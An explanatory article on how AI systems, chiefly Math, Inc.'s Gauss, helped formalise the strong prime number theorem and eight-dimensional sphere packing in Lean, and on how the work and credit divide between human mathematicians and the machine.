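# AI-assisted formalisation of research mathematics: who did what, and who gets the credit

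## What it takes to formalise a theorem

A proof assistant is software that lets people write definitions, theorems and proofs as code and checks every logical step. Formalising a theorem means writing it in a proof assistant's language along with a proof, usually one that mathematicians already accept. For decades people did this by hand. Since September 2025 AI systems have written more and more of the code, a practice called autoformalisation, and companies have announced formal proofs of some of the best-known theorems in mathematics. The machine's share of such a result depends on how much people had done before it started. Formalising takes several kinds of work, and an announcement can easily fail to distinguish them.

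Nearly all the recent projects use Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. They also build on Mathlib, Lean's community library of definitions and theorems that human reviewers have read. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, traces Mathlib to 2017, when Johannes Hölzl and the graduate student Mario Carneiro split parts of Lean's core library into a separate one. He puts it at 2.5 million lines today. Rothgang (2026), in *Introduction to Mathlib*, gives 285,000 theorems, 135,000 definitions and 770 contributors as of August 2026. A proof that needs the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality can cite it from Mathlib, but a project in a field that Mathlib does not cover has to formalise the field's basic definitions and theorems first.

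### Statement and proof

A Lean user usually writes a proof with tactics, short commands for common moves such as simplifying an expression or splitting an argument into cases. Lean expands these commands into a complete record of logical steps, which a small core program, the kernel, accepts or rejects. The kernel is the part that users have to trust. Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain in *Lean* that the proofs the kernel checks can come from an untrusted source, so a student's proof and a language model's proof go through the same test.

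The kernel cannot tell whether a statement is the one its author meant. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, gives a neat example on his blog, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The first line below is his, lightly adapted, and the second adds a claim to have proved it:

```
def Fermat : Prop := ∀ x y z n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
theorem fermat_holds : Fermat := by sorry
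```

A formalisation starts with a formal statement of the theorem. Someone might state Fermat's Last Theorem as "for all natural numbers x, y, z and n, if n is at least 3, then xⁿ + yⁿ is different from zⁿ". This compiles in Lean, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Requiring x, y and z to be positive fixes the statement.

The second line, where the proof belongs, has `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean accepts `sorry` in place of a proof of anything, even a falsehood, and only prints a warning. Nobody could replace this `sorry` with a real proof, because the kernel would reject every attempt.

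Here the mistake would come to light as soon as someone tried to prove the statement. A mistake that makes the statement too weak is more dangerous. If the first line covered only exponents divisible by 4, a case that Fermat could prove himself, Lean would accept a correct proof of it, and a careless reader might take it for the whole theorem. So somebody has to read the statement. Gonthier writes in *The Four Colour Theorem* that the statement is the only part of the formal proof that needs human review, and that the other 99.8% is self-checking. Other statements can take more reading, because the definitions they use must also be right. On Xena, Buzzard gives the example of a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions and supporting code beyond Mathlib.

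### The jobs in a project

It helps to treat a formalisation as eight jobs, although in practice they overlap and people go back to earlier ones.

The first job is choosing a proof route. Mathematicians write proofs for readers who can fill gaps, so the published argument may be a bad one to formalise. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no packing of equal balls in three-dimensional space is denser than the familiar cannonball pyramid. Their argument cut space into intricate cells. Hales (2024) recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that the text grew to nearly 600 pages when he prepared it for formalisation. In 2007 Christian Marchal found a simpler way to cut up space, and Hales rebuilt the proof around it. Until shortly before the end, he found that revising the mathematics moved the project forward more than writing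 code did. Only someone who knows the subject well enough to change the proof can do this job. The project also made a poor choice in keeping an algorithm for listing planar graphs that Hales had written around 1993 with no thought of verification. The algorithm stored redundant data about each graph, and the formalisers had to prove many lemmas to show that the data stayed consistent.

Definitions come next, and writing them takes skill in both mathematics and software design. The odd-order theorem, which Walter Feit and John Thompson proved in 1963, says that every finite group with an odd number of elements is solvable, meaning roughly that it breaks down into cyclic pieces of prime size. Textbooks treat each group as a separate object. *A Machine-Checked Proof of the Odd Order Theorem* (Gonthier, Asperti and colleagues, 2013) instead represents most groups as subsets of one larger group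 with a single multiplication, which avoids many maps between separate objects. Getting the underlying libraries right took more time than anything else in the project, and the preliminary theory made up almost 80% of the code. An awkward definition makes every later proof harder, and Lean gives no error message when a subtly wrong definition changes what the theorem means.

Stating the theorem takes a different sort of judgement, because the statement should be faithful and other people should be able to see that it is. Mathematicians usually put the Kepler conjecture in terms of density, which involves volumes and limits. Hales's team instead stated it as a bound on the number of ball centres. For any packing of balls of radius 1, there is a constant c such that, for every r ≥ 1, a ball of radius r contains at most πr³/√18 + cr² of the packing's centres. After division by r³, the error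 term tends to 0 as r grows, which leaves the density bound π/√18, about 0.74. A reader can check this statement without learning how the proof assistant handles volume.

Georges Gonthier, then at Microsoft Research, faced a different version of the problem of statements. In 2000 his group proved that part of the computer code behind the four-colour theorem was correct, but they then had to ask whether their formal description of "correct" was itself right. Gonthier (2008), in *Formal Proof*, concluded that the only way to resolve this was to formalise the entire theorem, whose statement (four colours suffice for any flat map) is far easier to judge.

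A blueprint splits a proof into small linked steps so that other people can help formalise it. It is written in ordinary mathematical language but with far more detail than a journal article. Min, He and colleagues (2026), in *Theory-Level Autoformalization*, point out that blueprints are closer in style to formal language than to textbook prose, and that they still take experts substantial time. According to Rothgang, the project on Carleson's theorem, a notoriously hard result about the convergence of Fourier series, had 28 contributors, many of them undergraduates or people from outside the field, who could each prove one lemma from the blueprint without mastering the whole argument. If the blueprint leaves out a hypothesis, a contributor may spend days on a lemma that is false as written. The text and the code also become inconsistent over time. Hales's team labelled each lemma with a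 random seven-letter tag that appeared in both, but still found it considerable work to keep them consistent.

At this point a project often consists of definitions and lemma statements with the placeholder `sorry` where each proof should be, and the team fills in the proofs until the development is "sorry-free". This takes fluency in the proof assistant and its library more than deep knowledge of the subject. Much of the time is spent searching for the names of facts that somebody has already proved, and Hales recorded about ten thousand of his own searches. In the odd-order project, one line of the source books became four or five lines of code. Bad work does less harm to correctness here than at other stages, because the kernel rejects false proofs, but it can leave others with long, slow and repetitive code. AI systems made their first large contributions at this stage. Min and colleagues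 describe early projects in which people wrote the blueprint and an AI agent worked through it lemma by lemma.

Checking a formalisation takes more than seeing the code compile. Rothgang advises reading the main statement, reading the definitions with particular care, and having Lean list the axioms the proof uses. The list should contain no axioms beyond three standard ones, and it will also show any leftover `sorry`, which counts as an axiom. For stronger assurance, a comparator checks the proof against a separate, trusted copy of the statement, and machine-written code needs further tests. Checking requires a suspicious reader who understands the mathematics. In the Kepler project, one part of the proof was formalised in a second proof assistant, Isabelle, and the team translated its conclusion by hand into the main one, HOL Light, as an unproved assumption. No kernel could catch a mistake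 in that translation, which Hales calls the weakest link in the whole project.

Refactoring turns code that works into code that people can read and reuse. It requires anticipating what future users will need, and teams under pressure tend to put it off. The odd-order team stopped to consolidate after each batch of new material and produced libraries that others could build on. The Kepler team mostly proved its lemmas in the narrowest form that met its needs. When John Harrison later reorganised part of HOL Light's analysis library, the project's proof scripts needed updating. Hales thinks the project still needs organising before others can use it.

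Merging code into a shared library is slow because people have to review it. Anyone may review a contribution to Mathlib, but one of 28 maintainers has to approve it, with help from 32 other reviewers. They look for general definitions that fit the rest of the library. For instance, Mathlib has no separate definition of a vector space because a vector space is a special case of a module. Rothgang suggests that newcomers start small and eventually aim for contributions of 100 to 200 lines. At 200 lines each, a development as long as the Kepler proof would take 2,500 submissions. Contributors who submit code they don't understand take up reviewers' time, and if reviewers miss a bad definition, other people's later work will depend on it.

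### How long it took people

Gonthier's four-colour project ran from 2000 to 2005, and he told Knies, in *Theorem Proof Gains Acclaim*, that he did it basically on his own. A team took six years to formalise the odd-order theorem, finishing in September 2012 with more than 150,000 lines, including roughly 4,000 definitions and 13,000 theorems. In January 2003, Hales announced a project to formalise his proof of the Kepler conjecture. The 1998 proof was still awaiting full publication, and its twelve referees had exhausted themselves trying to check it. The project finished in 2014, after about 20 work-years and half a million lines.

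People had become much faster at formalising theorems before they began using AI systems. The Liquid Tensor Experiment, a Lean formalisation of a recent theorem of Peter Scholze's, began in 2020 and took a year and a half. In 2023 Terence Tao and others formalised a new proof of Marton's conjecture, a problem in additive combinatorics, in three weeks, before submitting the paper. These theorems differ too much in size for a clean comparison, but a larger library and more experienced users surely account for some of the gain. The eleven years of the Kepler project are therefore a poor baseline for judging how much time an AI system saves today.

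### Two kinds of credit

Discovering a proof means finding out why a theorem is true, whereas a formaliser usually starts with that explanation and has to express it so completely that a machine can check it. People can formalise a proof without fully understanding it. According to a presentation on Lean by its developers (2026), Scholze had lingering doubts about his own argument, and a team led by Johan Commelin verified and simplified it without fully understanding it, making only minor corrections.

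Formalisation can also yield new mathematics. While working on the four-colour theorem, Gonthier found what he believed to be a new combinatorial definition of planarity. A theorem can be worth formalising even if nobody doubts it. For example, Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*, took up a result of Maryna Viazovska's to understand it better and to build libraries for later work.

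Credit for a formalisation is separate from credit for the theorem. Feit and Thompson proved the odd-order theorem, and Gonthier and fourteen co-authors formalised it half a century later. Hales is unusual in having a large share of the credit for both proving and formalising the same result. The distinction is easier to miss when a company reports that its system has "proved" a famous theorem, because "proved" could mean that the system discovered a new proof or formalised an old one.

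By September 2026 the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow could write on his blog, Computational Complexity (2026), that nobody needs to write Lean code by hand any more. The main steps on the way there and since, with most of the dates from Hales, were these:

- September 2025: Math, Inc. formalises the strong prime number theorem, with people giving guidance when its system gets stuck.
- January 2026: Josef Urban reports 130,000 lines of formal topology, from a standard textbook, in two weeks.
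- February 2026: Math, Inc.'s system Gauss completes the human-led formalisation of sphere packing in 8 dimensions.
- March 2026: Math, Inc. announces the 24-dimensional case.
- May 2026: a group at Meta formalises large parts of 26 mathematics textbooks.
- July 2026: the odd-order theorem gets its first Lean proof, listed on the package registry Reservoir.
- 4 September 2026: Anthropic announces a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines written in 11 days.
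- 8 September 2026: OpenAI announces a new theorem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, with a Lean proof attached.
- October 2026: OpenAI releases 722 mathematics papers, fewer than half of them with Lean code.
- By 12 November 2026: the company Axiom announces a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, as Xena reports.

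## The strong prime number theorem, 2025

Math, Inc. announced its formalisation of the strong prime number theorem on 11 September 2025. Within two hours, people on Zulip, the Lean community's public chat, were asking how much of the code a machine had written, and Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. was answering. Readers can compare his answers with the code repository and with twenty months of messages from an earlier volunteer project whose work the company used.

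### The theorem and its error term

Write π(x) for the number of primes up to x. The prime number theorem gives its approximate size for large x, and Siu (2024), in *prime number theorem*, states the dominant term as x/log x, with the natural logarithm. There are 50,847,534 primes up to a billion, and x/log x comes to about 48.3 million, which is 5% too low. The logarithmic integral Li(x), the integral of 1/log t from 2 to x, does far better and misses by only about 1,700. The strong form of the theorem limits how large that miss can be:

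π(x) = Li(x) + O(x · exp(−c√(log x)))

Here c is a positive constant, and O(…) stands for a quantity no bigger than a fixed multiple of the expression in brackets. Number theorists call this the classical error term. It is eventually smaller than x divided by any power of log x.

The usual proof goes through the Riemann zeta function ζ(s), a function of a complex number s. The plain theorem follows from the fact that ζ has no zeros on the line where s has real part 1. An error term also requires a strip to the left of that line with no zeros in it. Suppose that at height t the strip has width c/(log t)^k. Integrating along a path inside the strip, up to some height T, gives an error of about x/T from cutting the integral off and another of about x · exp(−c · log x/(log T)^k) from the path itself. Raising T shrinks the first and enlarges the second, and they balance when log T is roughly (log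 x)^(1/(k+1)). The classical strip has k = 1, which is why the square root of log x appears in the classical error term.

Showing that the strip is that wide requires controlling ζ near its zeros. Mathlib lacked two standard tools for this: Hadamard factorisation, which writes a function as a product over its zeros, and the Borel–Carathéodory theorem, which bounds a complex function on a disc using only its real part on a larger disc.

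Lean was behind other proof assistants on this theorem. People had formalised the plain version in Isabelle, HOL Light and Metamath years earlier, and in May 2024 Song and Yao published an Isabelle proof of the strong form, with the explicit constant c = 1/3653, in *Prime Number Theorem with Remainder Term*. Sixteen months later, Gauss, an AI formalisation agent from Math, Inc., produced the first known Lean proof of the strong form.

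### The Kontorovich–Tao project

Alex Kontorovich, a number theorist at Rutgers University, and Terence Tao began an open project called PrimeNumberTheoremAnd, or PNT+, in January 2024. They wanted a proof of the prime number theorem that would extend to Chebotarev's density theorem, a much more general result that a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would need. Their blueprint, *Prime Number Theorem And*, describes three routes to the theorem. The quickest built on a project of Michael Stoll's that lacked only the Wiener–Ikehara theorem. The second used contour integrals to get a moderately good error term, and the third used Hadamard factorisation to get the classical one. Kontorovich posted numbered lists of small lemmas on Zulip, and volunteers claimed them one at a time.

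The plan changed on 12 March 2024, when Kontorovich (2024), in *Outstanding Tasks, V5*, described a way to get an error term with no new complex analysis, using an elementary technique, partial summation. This method gives a much thinner strip, with k = 9, so the square root of log x in the error term becomes (log x)^(1/10). He named this version MediumPNT and thought it good enough for almost any application. He also removed the strong form from the blueprint, perhaps temporarily, and wondered whether to pursue it or go straight on to Dirichlet's and Chebotarev's theorems.

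Work then slowed. In *restarting progress*, Kontorovich (2024) apologised in September for a long delay and asked for volunteers to clean up code that was becoming unwieldy. The plain theorem was done by then. In early July 2025, a volunteer, Alastair Irving, wrote in the thread *Things to work on* (2025) that he thought the medium form was "very close". By the end of that month, the index of the project's channel, *PrimeNumberTheorem+*, listed a thread titled "MediumPNT is Done!". Kontorovich recalls in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) that software engineers with a few free hours at weekends had been making slow progress on the lemmas, until participants at a workshop worked on them eight hours a day for five days and finished.

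About six weeks before Math, Inc.'s announcement, PNT+ had working code for deriving a count of primes from a zero-free strip. It lacked the complex analysis for the wider strip, which its organisers had set aside.

### What Gauss started from

Jesse Han, Jared Lichtman and Christian Szegedy lead Math, Inc., formerly Morph. The formalisation took three weeks and contains about 25,000 lines and 1,100 theorems and definitions, according to the README of the code repository, Math, Inc.'s *The strong Prime Number Theorem*. The company's previous milestone, in June 2025, was 3,500 lines long, according to Math, Inc.'s *Completing the Formal Proof of Higher-Dimensional Sphere Packing* (2026).

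The README lists seven Lean files. Gauss generated four of them, on complex analysis, logarithmic derivatives, the zeta function and the zero-free region. The other three, including the file for the strong theorem itself, are adapted from PNT+. Poiroux (2025), in *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*, explained that a few statements in the adapted files had to change to fit the stronger conclusion, chiefly in the exponent, and that Gauss repaired the proofs. Maksym Radziwill, a contributor to the medium form, compared the two versions and reported in Kontorovich's thread *Merging with Morph* (2025) that big chunks of the PNT+ file had gone into the new one with minor changes. Broadly, Gauss supplied the complex analysis that Kontorovich had chosen to avoid, and much of the code for the last stage was written by humans and adapted to the new exponent.

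Kevin Buzzard asked whether Math, Inc. had trained Gauss on PNT+, and Poiroux replied that it had not. The language models underlying Gauss may still have been trained on the project's public code, but this hardly matters here because the team used that code directly.

People also wrote the blueprint, although a language model drafted some of its informal proofs. Math, Inc. calls the blueprint "high-level" in the README. Adam Topaz, a mathematician who read it, thought that description "pretty generous", because most of the lemmas were steps that an ordinary proof would leave implicit. Poiroux agreed that it was dense by the standards of other projects. His team was using it to guide Gauss.

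### What people did during the run

Gauss worked mostly upwards from the simplest lemmas. When it failed to prove one, it returned an analysis of what had gone wrong. Sometimes the Lean statement did not match the blueprint, sometimes the step was too big, and sometimes the blueprint's claim was false. A mathematician then revised the blueprint, often by adding intermediate statements. One lemma, about constructing an antiderivative, has its own network of smaller lemmas. Poiroux added that Gauss could prove larger steps as the run approached the final theorem.

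The team also checked the most important Lean statements by hand. Jason Rute, who works on AI for theorem proving, gave a toy example of what can go wrong. Someone who needs the fact that 1/2 < 1 might write just that in Lean, which would treat the numbers as natural numbers and round 1/2 down to 0. The lemma is true and has a one-line proof, but it is useless wherever the argument needs the real number 1/2. Poiroux confirmed that similar errors had happened a few times. Gauss sometimes skipped the bad lemmas later and sometimes used them, and people had to step in when a wrong statement turned out to be unprovable.

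People make such mistakes too. Kontorovich (2025) recalls in *The Shape of Math To Come* that he tried Google DeepMind's prover AlphaProof on PNT+ that spring, and it disproved "embarrassingly many" of the statements he had written, usually because he had left out an assumption. He concluded that a mathematician has to take personal responsibility for formal statements. Szegedy told him that wrong statements don't matter, since mathematicians will eventually find and fix the useful ones, though Szegedy's own company did not wait for that to happen on this project.

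Poiroux did not say how many interventions there were or how many hours they took, so the human share of the work is hard to quantify. In February 2026, after Gauss had completed the eight-dimensional sphere packing proof, he wrote in Hariharan's thread *Discussion for Autoformalization* (2026) that this time, unlike with the strong prime number theorem, his team had neither adjusted the blueprint nor given any mathematical hints. By then the company had an interest in stressing how far Gauss had come. But his remark about the blueprint matches what he had said in September, and adding intermediate statements to a proof surely counts as a hint.

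### A name for it

Kontorovich already had a term for this way of working, "quasi-autoformalization". He divides the labour into four roles. A Decomposer breaks a proof into small explicit steps, a Translator turns them into Lean statements with `sorry` in place of the proofs, a Solver tries to fill in the proofs, and a Conductor decides what to do about failures. In the Gauss run, by his account, Lichtman served as Decomposer while Gauss translated and solved. He calls it "quasi" because a person may step in whenever that speeds things up. He wants Mathlib to grow faster and doesn't mind whether the system is autonomous.

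In October 2026 Hales used the same word as a reservation, calling the process "merely" quasi because people had to give more guidance whenever the AI got stuck. The two men agree about the facts, but Hales was writing after a year in which systems had formalised several large theorems with much less help. By then, the division of labour that had seemed sensible in 2025 looked like a shortcoming.

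### How Math, Inc. described it

Math, Inc. disclosed most of this. Its project page describes the formalisation as "AI-generated" and also mentions "targeted human scaffolding and review of key lemmas and strategies". The README identifies the files that came from PNT+ but credits the project, not the people who wrote them.

Still, "targeted" understates the work of writing the blueprint and revising it throughout the run, and "AI-generated" is imprecise for a repository whose main theorem is in a file adapted from human code. The shorter versions left out more. In *Gauss*, the abstract for an MIT seminar, Lichtman and Han (2025) wrote that they had obtained the proof with Gauss, "completing a challenge set in January 2024" by Kontorovich and Tao. Their description has some support, since the PNT+ README, *PrimeNumberTheoremAnd*, gives the classical error term as the objective. But the abstract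 does not mention that Kontorovich and Tao had also supplied part of the solution.

Rute was uneasy about Math, Inc. comparing its three weeks with the roughly 18 months that PNT+ had taken. Many PNT+ volunteers were learning Lean as they went, and he thought experienced formalisers could have been much quicker. The comparison is also uneven because the volunteers spent those months on the plain and medium forms and on related theorems, and the strong form was off the blueprint for much of that time. Math, Inc. also started with their code, so part of their 18 months should be added to its three weeks.

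### What the volunteers made of it

Kontorovich had known about the result for some weeks. He called it "a great achievement" with "many caveats", and greeted it in the PNT+ channel with a "woohoo!". He guessed that PNT+ was missing only the Borel–Carathéodory theorem, and that it could complete the strong form with about 1,000 of Gauss's lines. Irving thought it would need closer to half of the code. If Kontorovich was right, most of what Gauss wrote was padding or duplicated existing work. Irving's estimate seems safer, because he listed further steps the project lacked, such as expressing the logarithmic derivative as a sum over zeros.

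A volunteer, Shuhao Song, apparently the co-author of the Isabelle proof, had already claimed Borel–Carathéodory as his task when he was scooped, and Kontorovich apologised to him. Rute pointed out that people who had joined PNT+ to learn Lean would now have to find something else to practise on. Rute also asked Buzzard how he would feel if Math, Inc. scooped his project on Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard said he would be "elated", but doubted that such systems could handle definitions. Rute had counted only about 30 definitions in the Gauss code, all basic, and suspected that the company had picked a theorem that needed few new ones.

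Tao thought the episode had exposed goals that PNT+ had never written down. The project's official aim was to produce formal proofs of certain theorems, but its members also cared how the proofs were organised and how people arrived at them, partly because they hoped to generalise the arguments to Chebotarev's theorem. He was happy to leave routine technical lemmas to any tool that could prove them, but for the higher levels of the argument he wanted code that people had written or reworked.

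The volunteers decided to adopt Math, Inc.'s blueprint and prove its steps again. In October 2025 Radziwill wrote a new proof of Borel–Carathéodory and then improved a constant in a related bound. In January 2026, according to Rossi's thread *Math-Inc Pulls* (2026), his proof had been pending for nearly three months for inclusion in Mathlib. In the same thread Irving pointed out that an argument in the blueprint, which PNT+ was now using for the strong form, wrongly treated the logarithm of a complex function as single-valued.

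### The two-day rerun

A later version of Gauss reportedly repeated the work in two to three days, which would make it seven to ten times faster than the first version. Both runs had the same target, so this speedup is a better measure of progress than the comparison with PNT+.

The new version needed less help, but this is weak evidence that it is better at mathematics. By then a finished blueprint existed, with extra steps where the first version had failed, and a complete Lean proof was in a public repository. A system that starts from the revised blueprint benefits from those human repairs even if nobody intervenes during the run. Running more agents in parallel would also save days without making any of them better at mathematics. A more convincing test would start from the original blueprint, or better still from a textbook, and give the system no access to the earlier proof.

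## Sphere packing in eight dimensions: what people built and what Gauss completed

By the end of January 2026, a newer version of Gauss had finished formalising Maryna Viazovska's solution of the sphere packing problem in eight dimensions, for which she won a Fields Medal in 2022. A group of mathematicians had been working on the formalisation in Lean for almost two years. They had already settled the definitions and the statement of the theorem, and had written a blueprint and about 20,000 lines of code. They later described the work in a paper with Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc., who also answered detailed questions on Zulip. The division of work is therefore clearer here than for the strong prime number theorem.

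### The theorem

A sphere packing is an arrangement of equal balls that do not overlap, and its density is the fraction of space that the balls fill. Viazovska proved in 2016 that no packing in eight dimensions has a density above π⁴/384, or about 0.254. The E8 lattice attains this density. It consists of the points whose eight coordinates add up to an even number and are either all integers or all halves of odd integers. The closest points are √2 apart, so each can be the centre of a ball of radius √2/2. There is one lattice point per unit of volume, so the density is the volume of one ball, which is π⁴/384.

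The hard part is ruling out anything denser. In 2003 Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies showed that a single function could do it. Suppose that a function f on eight-dimensional space is smooth and falls off rapidly, write f̂ for its Fourier transform, and suppose also that:

- f(x) ≤ 0 whenever x is at least √2 from the origin;
- f̂(y) ≥ 0 for every y;
- f(0) and f̂(0) are equal and positive.

Hariharan (2025), in *Viazovska's Magic Function in Dimension 8*, proves the general bound, and the idea is easiest to see for a packing whose centres form a lattice. Let V be the volume of space per centre. The Poisson summation formula equates a sum over the lattice with a sum over a related lattice, its dual:

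Σ f(x) = (1/V) · Σ f̂(y)

The centres are at least √2 apart, so every term on the left except f(0) is zero or negative, and the left side is at most f(0). No term on the right is negative, so the right side is at least f̂(0)/V. Since f(0) = f̂(0), V must be at least 1. A packing can therefore have at most one centre per unit of volume, and E8 has exactly one. A similar sum gives the same bound for packings that repeat a pattern of several balls, which can come arbitrarily close to the best possible density.

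Cohn and Elkies could not find such a function for E8, but their argument restricts what it can look like. For E8 both inequalities must be equalities, and E8 is its own dual, so f and f̂ must both be zero at every lattice point except the origin. Those points lie at distances √2, √4, √6 and so on from the origin. Since f̂ is never negative, it must touch zero at each of these distances without crossing it, which makes each a double zero. Beyond √2, f is never positive, so its zeros at √4, √6 and so on must also be double. It is hard to control a function and its Fourier transform at the same time, and nobody found a suitable function for thirteen years.

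### The magic function

Viazovska's function, which mathematicians call the magic function, is a combination of two pieces, a and b. The Fourier transform leaves a unchanged and reverses the sign of b. Each piece is a sum of integrals along paths in the complex plane, and each integrand contains the factor e^(πi|x|²z). For a fixed z this factor is a Gaussian in x, and its eight-dimensional Fourier transform is z⁻⁴ · e^(πi|x|²(−1/z)), which has −1/z in the exponent in place of z.

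Modular forms are functions on the upper half-plane, the complex numbers with positive imaginary part, that change in a simple way under the substitution z ↦ −1/z. For example, the Eisenstein series E₄ satisfies E₄(−1/z) = z⁴E₄(z). Quasimodular forms such as E₂ follow a similar rule with a correction term. Viazovska built the function a from φ₀ = (E₂E₄ − E₆)²/Δ, where Δ is another modular form, and the function b from ψ, which is made of theta functions.

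At a distance r > √2 from the origin, moving the paths of integration gives the magic function g a much more useful form, with C a positive constant:

g(x) = C · sin²(πr²/2) · ∫ A(t) e^(−πr²t) dt

The integral runs over all t > 0. The squared sine provides the double zeros, and the sign of g now depends only on A. The Fourier transform of g has the same form with another function B in place of A. The last step of the proof is to show two inequalities for every t > 0:

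A(t) = −t²φ₀(i/t) − (36/π²)ψ(it) < 0

B(t) = −t²φ₀(i/t) + (36/π²)ψ(it) > 0

The second is delicate because its two terms both grow like e^(2πt) and nearly cancel.

### What the human team built

Viazovska met Sidharth Hariharan, then an undergraduate on exchange in Lausanne, at a lecture Kevin Buzzard gave there in November 2023. According to the Sphere Packing Project's blog, Hariharan hoped to learn the proof from its discoverer by formalising it. They started the project in March 2024. *Sphere Packing in Lean*, by Birkbeck, Hariharan and colleagues, reports that Viazovska wrote the original blueprint herself, at Buzzard's suggestion. After she announced the project that May, Chris Birkbeck (a number theorist at the University of East Anglia), Seewoo Lee (a PhD student at Berkeley) and Gareth Ma (an undergraduate at Warwick) joined. Bhavik Mehta of Imperial College London followed. The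 team kept the repository private until June 2025 so that outside contributions would not affect Hariharan's master's thesis.

Ma wrote much of the basic theory of packings. In Lean, a `SpherePacking` consists of a set of centres and a separation distance, with proofs that the distance is positive and that any two centres are at least that far apart. A further definition places a ball of half that radius around each centre. To define density, the team took the fraction of a large ball around the origin that the packing fills, and then the limit superior of that fraction as the large ball grows, since an irregular packing may have no ordinary limit. The sphere packing constant is the supremum of the densities of all packings. With these definitions the theorem takes one line:

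```
theorem SpherePacking.MainTheorem : SpherePackingConstant 8 = E8Packing.density
```

The formal statement of the eight-dimensional theorem follows the textbook definition of density and relies on Mathlib for volumes and limits, which Hales's team had kept out of their statement of the Kepler conjecture. The value π⁴/384 comes from a separate calculation for E8 and does not appear in the statement.

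People had settled the definitions and the theorem statement beforehand, which gave Gauss a clear goal and let the team check later that it had proved the intended theorem. The team confirmed that Gauss had not modified any of their definitions and that the proof used only Lean's standard axioms. They also looked for metaprogramming tricks, code that interferes with how Lean processes a proof. David Renshaw, an engineer at the Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics, did further manual checks and ran lean4checker, which rechecks compiled proofs with Lean's kernel.

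**Contours.** Viazovska's paper does not specify every path of integration, or contour, because the choice does not affect the value of the integrals. By Cauchy's theorem, two paths with the same endpoints give the same integral if the integrand is holomorphic (differentiable as a complex function) in the region between them. In Lean the team had to choose, and Hariharan began with a triangular contour, which he used to bound one integral. But Mathlib had Cauchy's theorem only for rectangles with horizontal and vertical sides, so he redefined a and b with six integrals each, along vertical and horizontal lines. He then took a limit to extend the theorem to rectangles of infinite height, which he needed for the formula with the squared sine.

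Choosing infinite rectangles made one half of the analysis easier and the other half harder. Starting in December 2025, volunteers led by Tito Sacchi, a student at the University of Pavia, used them to work on the squared-sine formula. But proving that the Fourier transform preserves a and reverses the sign of b requires replacing z with −1/z, which turns straight lines into circular arcs. Hariharan knew this when he chose rectangles. He expected an infinite version for curved contours to be even harder to formalise, and he hoped to find a workaround for the arcs. He had not found one when Gauss started.

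Viazovska proved the two inequalities partly by computer, using interval arithmetic, which tracks guaranteed upper and lower bounds through a calculation. Dan Romik found a proof without a computer in 2023. In 2024, eight years after Viazovska's proof, Lee, a student, found a more algebraic one that uses derivatives of quasimodular forms. Hariharan and colleagues write that the team adopted Lee's proof because it was more convenient to formalise and gave them an opportunity to develop the theory of quasimodular forms in Lean. The formal proof therefore follows Lee's argument rather than Viazovska's at this step, and Gauss had no large numerical computation to verify. The team's own code for the inequalities was still in progress when Gauss finished.

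Modular forms of a given weight (the power of z in their transformation rule) make up a finite-dimensional vector space. The project needed the exact dimensions of these spaces, which give a quick way to prove identities. In a space of dimension 1, two forms are equal if their leading coefficients agree. The team used this kind of argument to show, for example, that Δ = (E₄³ − E₆²)/1728.

The textbook proof of the dimension formula integrates around the boundary of a region with a curved edge. In *Formalizing modular forms* (2026), David Loeffler calls this "very difficult to formalize" because it requires writing down the contour explicitly and proving which points lie inside it, which is harder still if the function has zeros on the boundary. Loeffler and Birkbeck avoided contours. In autumn 2024, following a suggestion of Alex Kontorovich's, they proved that there are no nonzero modular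 forms of negative weight. Multiplying by Δ raises the weight by 12 and matches all the forms of one weight with the forms of the higher weight that vanish at infinity, so the dimensions can be worked out in steps of 12, starting from the negative weights, where they are zero.

Gauss could use all of this. The blueprint also included a corollary, not needed for the main theorem, about modular forms with fewer symmetries. People had formalised only the case of negative weight, but Gauss proved the whole result. Math, Inc. lost it when shortening the code, and Poiroux put it back within an hour after Birkbeck said he wanted it for Mathlib.

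Viazovska's proof involves a lot of computation, and Lean lacked automation for complex numbers. Its standard arithmetic tactic, `norm_num`, could not prove that (1 + i)(1 + i·i·i) = 2. Heather Macbeth, who is experienced in writing automation for Lean, drafted a tactic for this, `norm_numI`, and Hariharan and Yunzhou Xie filled in the draft. The tactic splits a complex expression into real and imaginary parts, simplifies each with `norm_num` and puts them back together. Gauss later corrected it when someone at Math, Inc. asked it to. A second tactic, `tendsto_cont`, handles limits of expressions built from several functions whose limits are known.

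### The contour that touches the real line

The hardest gap was the proof that the Fourier transform preserves a and changes the sign of b. One of the integrals in a runs straight up from −1 to −1 + i, and the next runs across to i. The Fourier transform and the substitution of −1/z turn these segments into two quarter-circles, one from 1 to (1 + i)/2 and the other from there to i. The integral along these arcs must equal the integral along two straight lines, up from 1 to 1 + i and across to i, which are the paths of two other integrals in a. The transform then only rearranges the integrals, so their sum stays the same. For b, it rearranges them in the same way but also changes their sign.

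On paper this is a routine use of Cauchy's theorem. A general version in Lean would need a definition of the region inside a curve. That definition usually comes from the Jordan curve theorem, which nobody had formalised in Lean. When Hariharan met Thomas Hales in March 2025, Hales first asked how the project would manage without it. The region here is simple enough to describe explicitly, but Hariharan still had no formal proof. He considered approximating each arc with ever smaller squares and taking a limit, but expected even the sequence of paths to be difficult to define in Lean.

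The endpoint at 1 causes a second problem because it lies on the real line, where φ₀ is not defined. The integrand is therefore not holomorphic on any open region containing the whole contour. In Massot's thread *Complex analysis* (2025), Antoine Chambert-Loir suggested formalising a short general proof of Cauchy's theorem, but that proof assumes such a region exists. Buzzard then worried that the integral might not exist. Near 1 the integrand contains φ₀(−1/(z − 1)) · (z − 1)². At z = 1 + iε this is −ε² · φ₀(i/ε), so whether the integral exists near 1 depends on how φ₀ behaves when the imaginary part of its argument is large.

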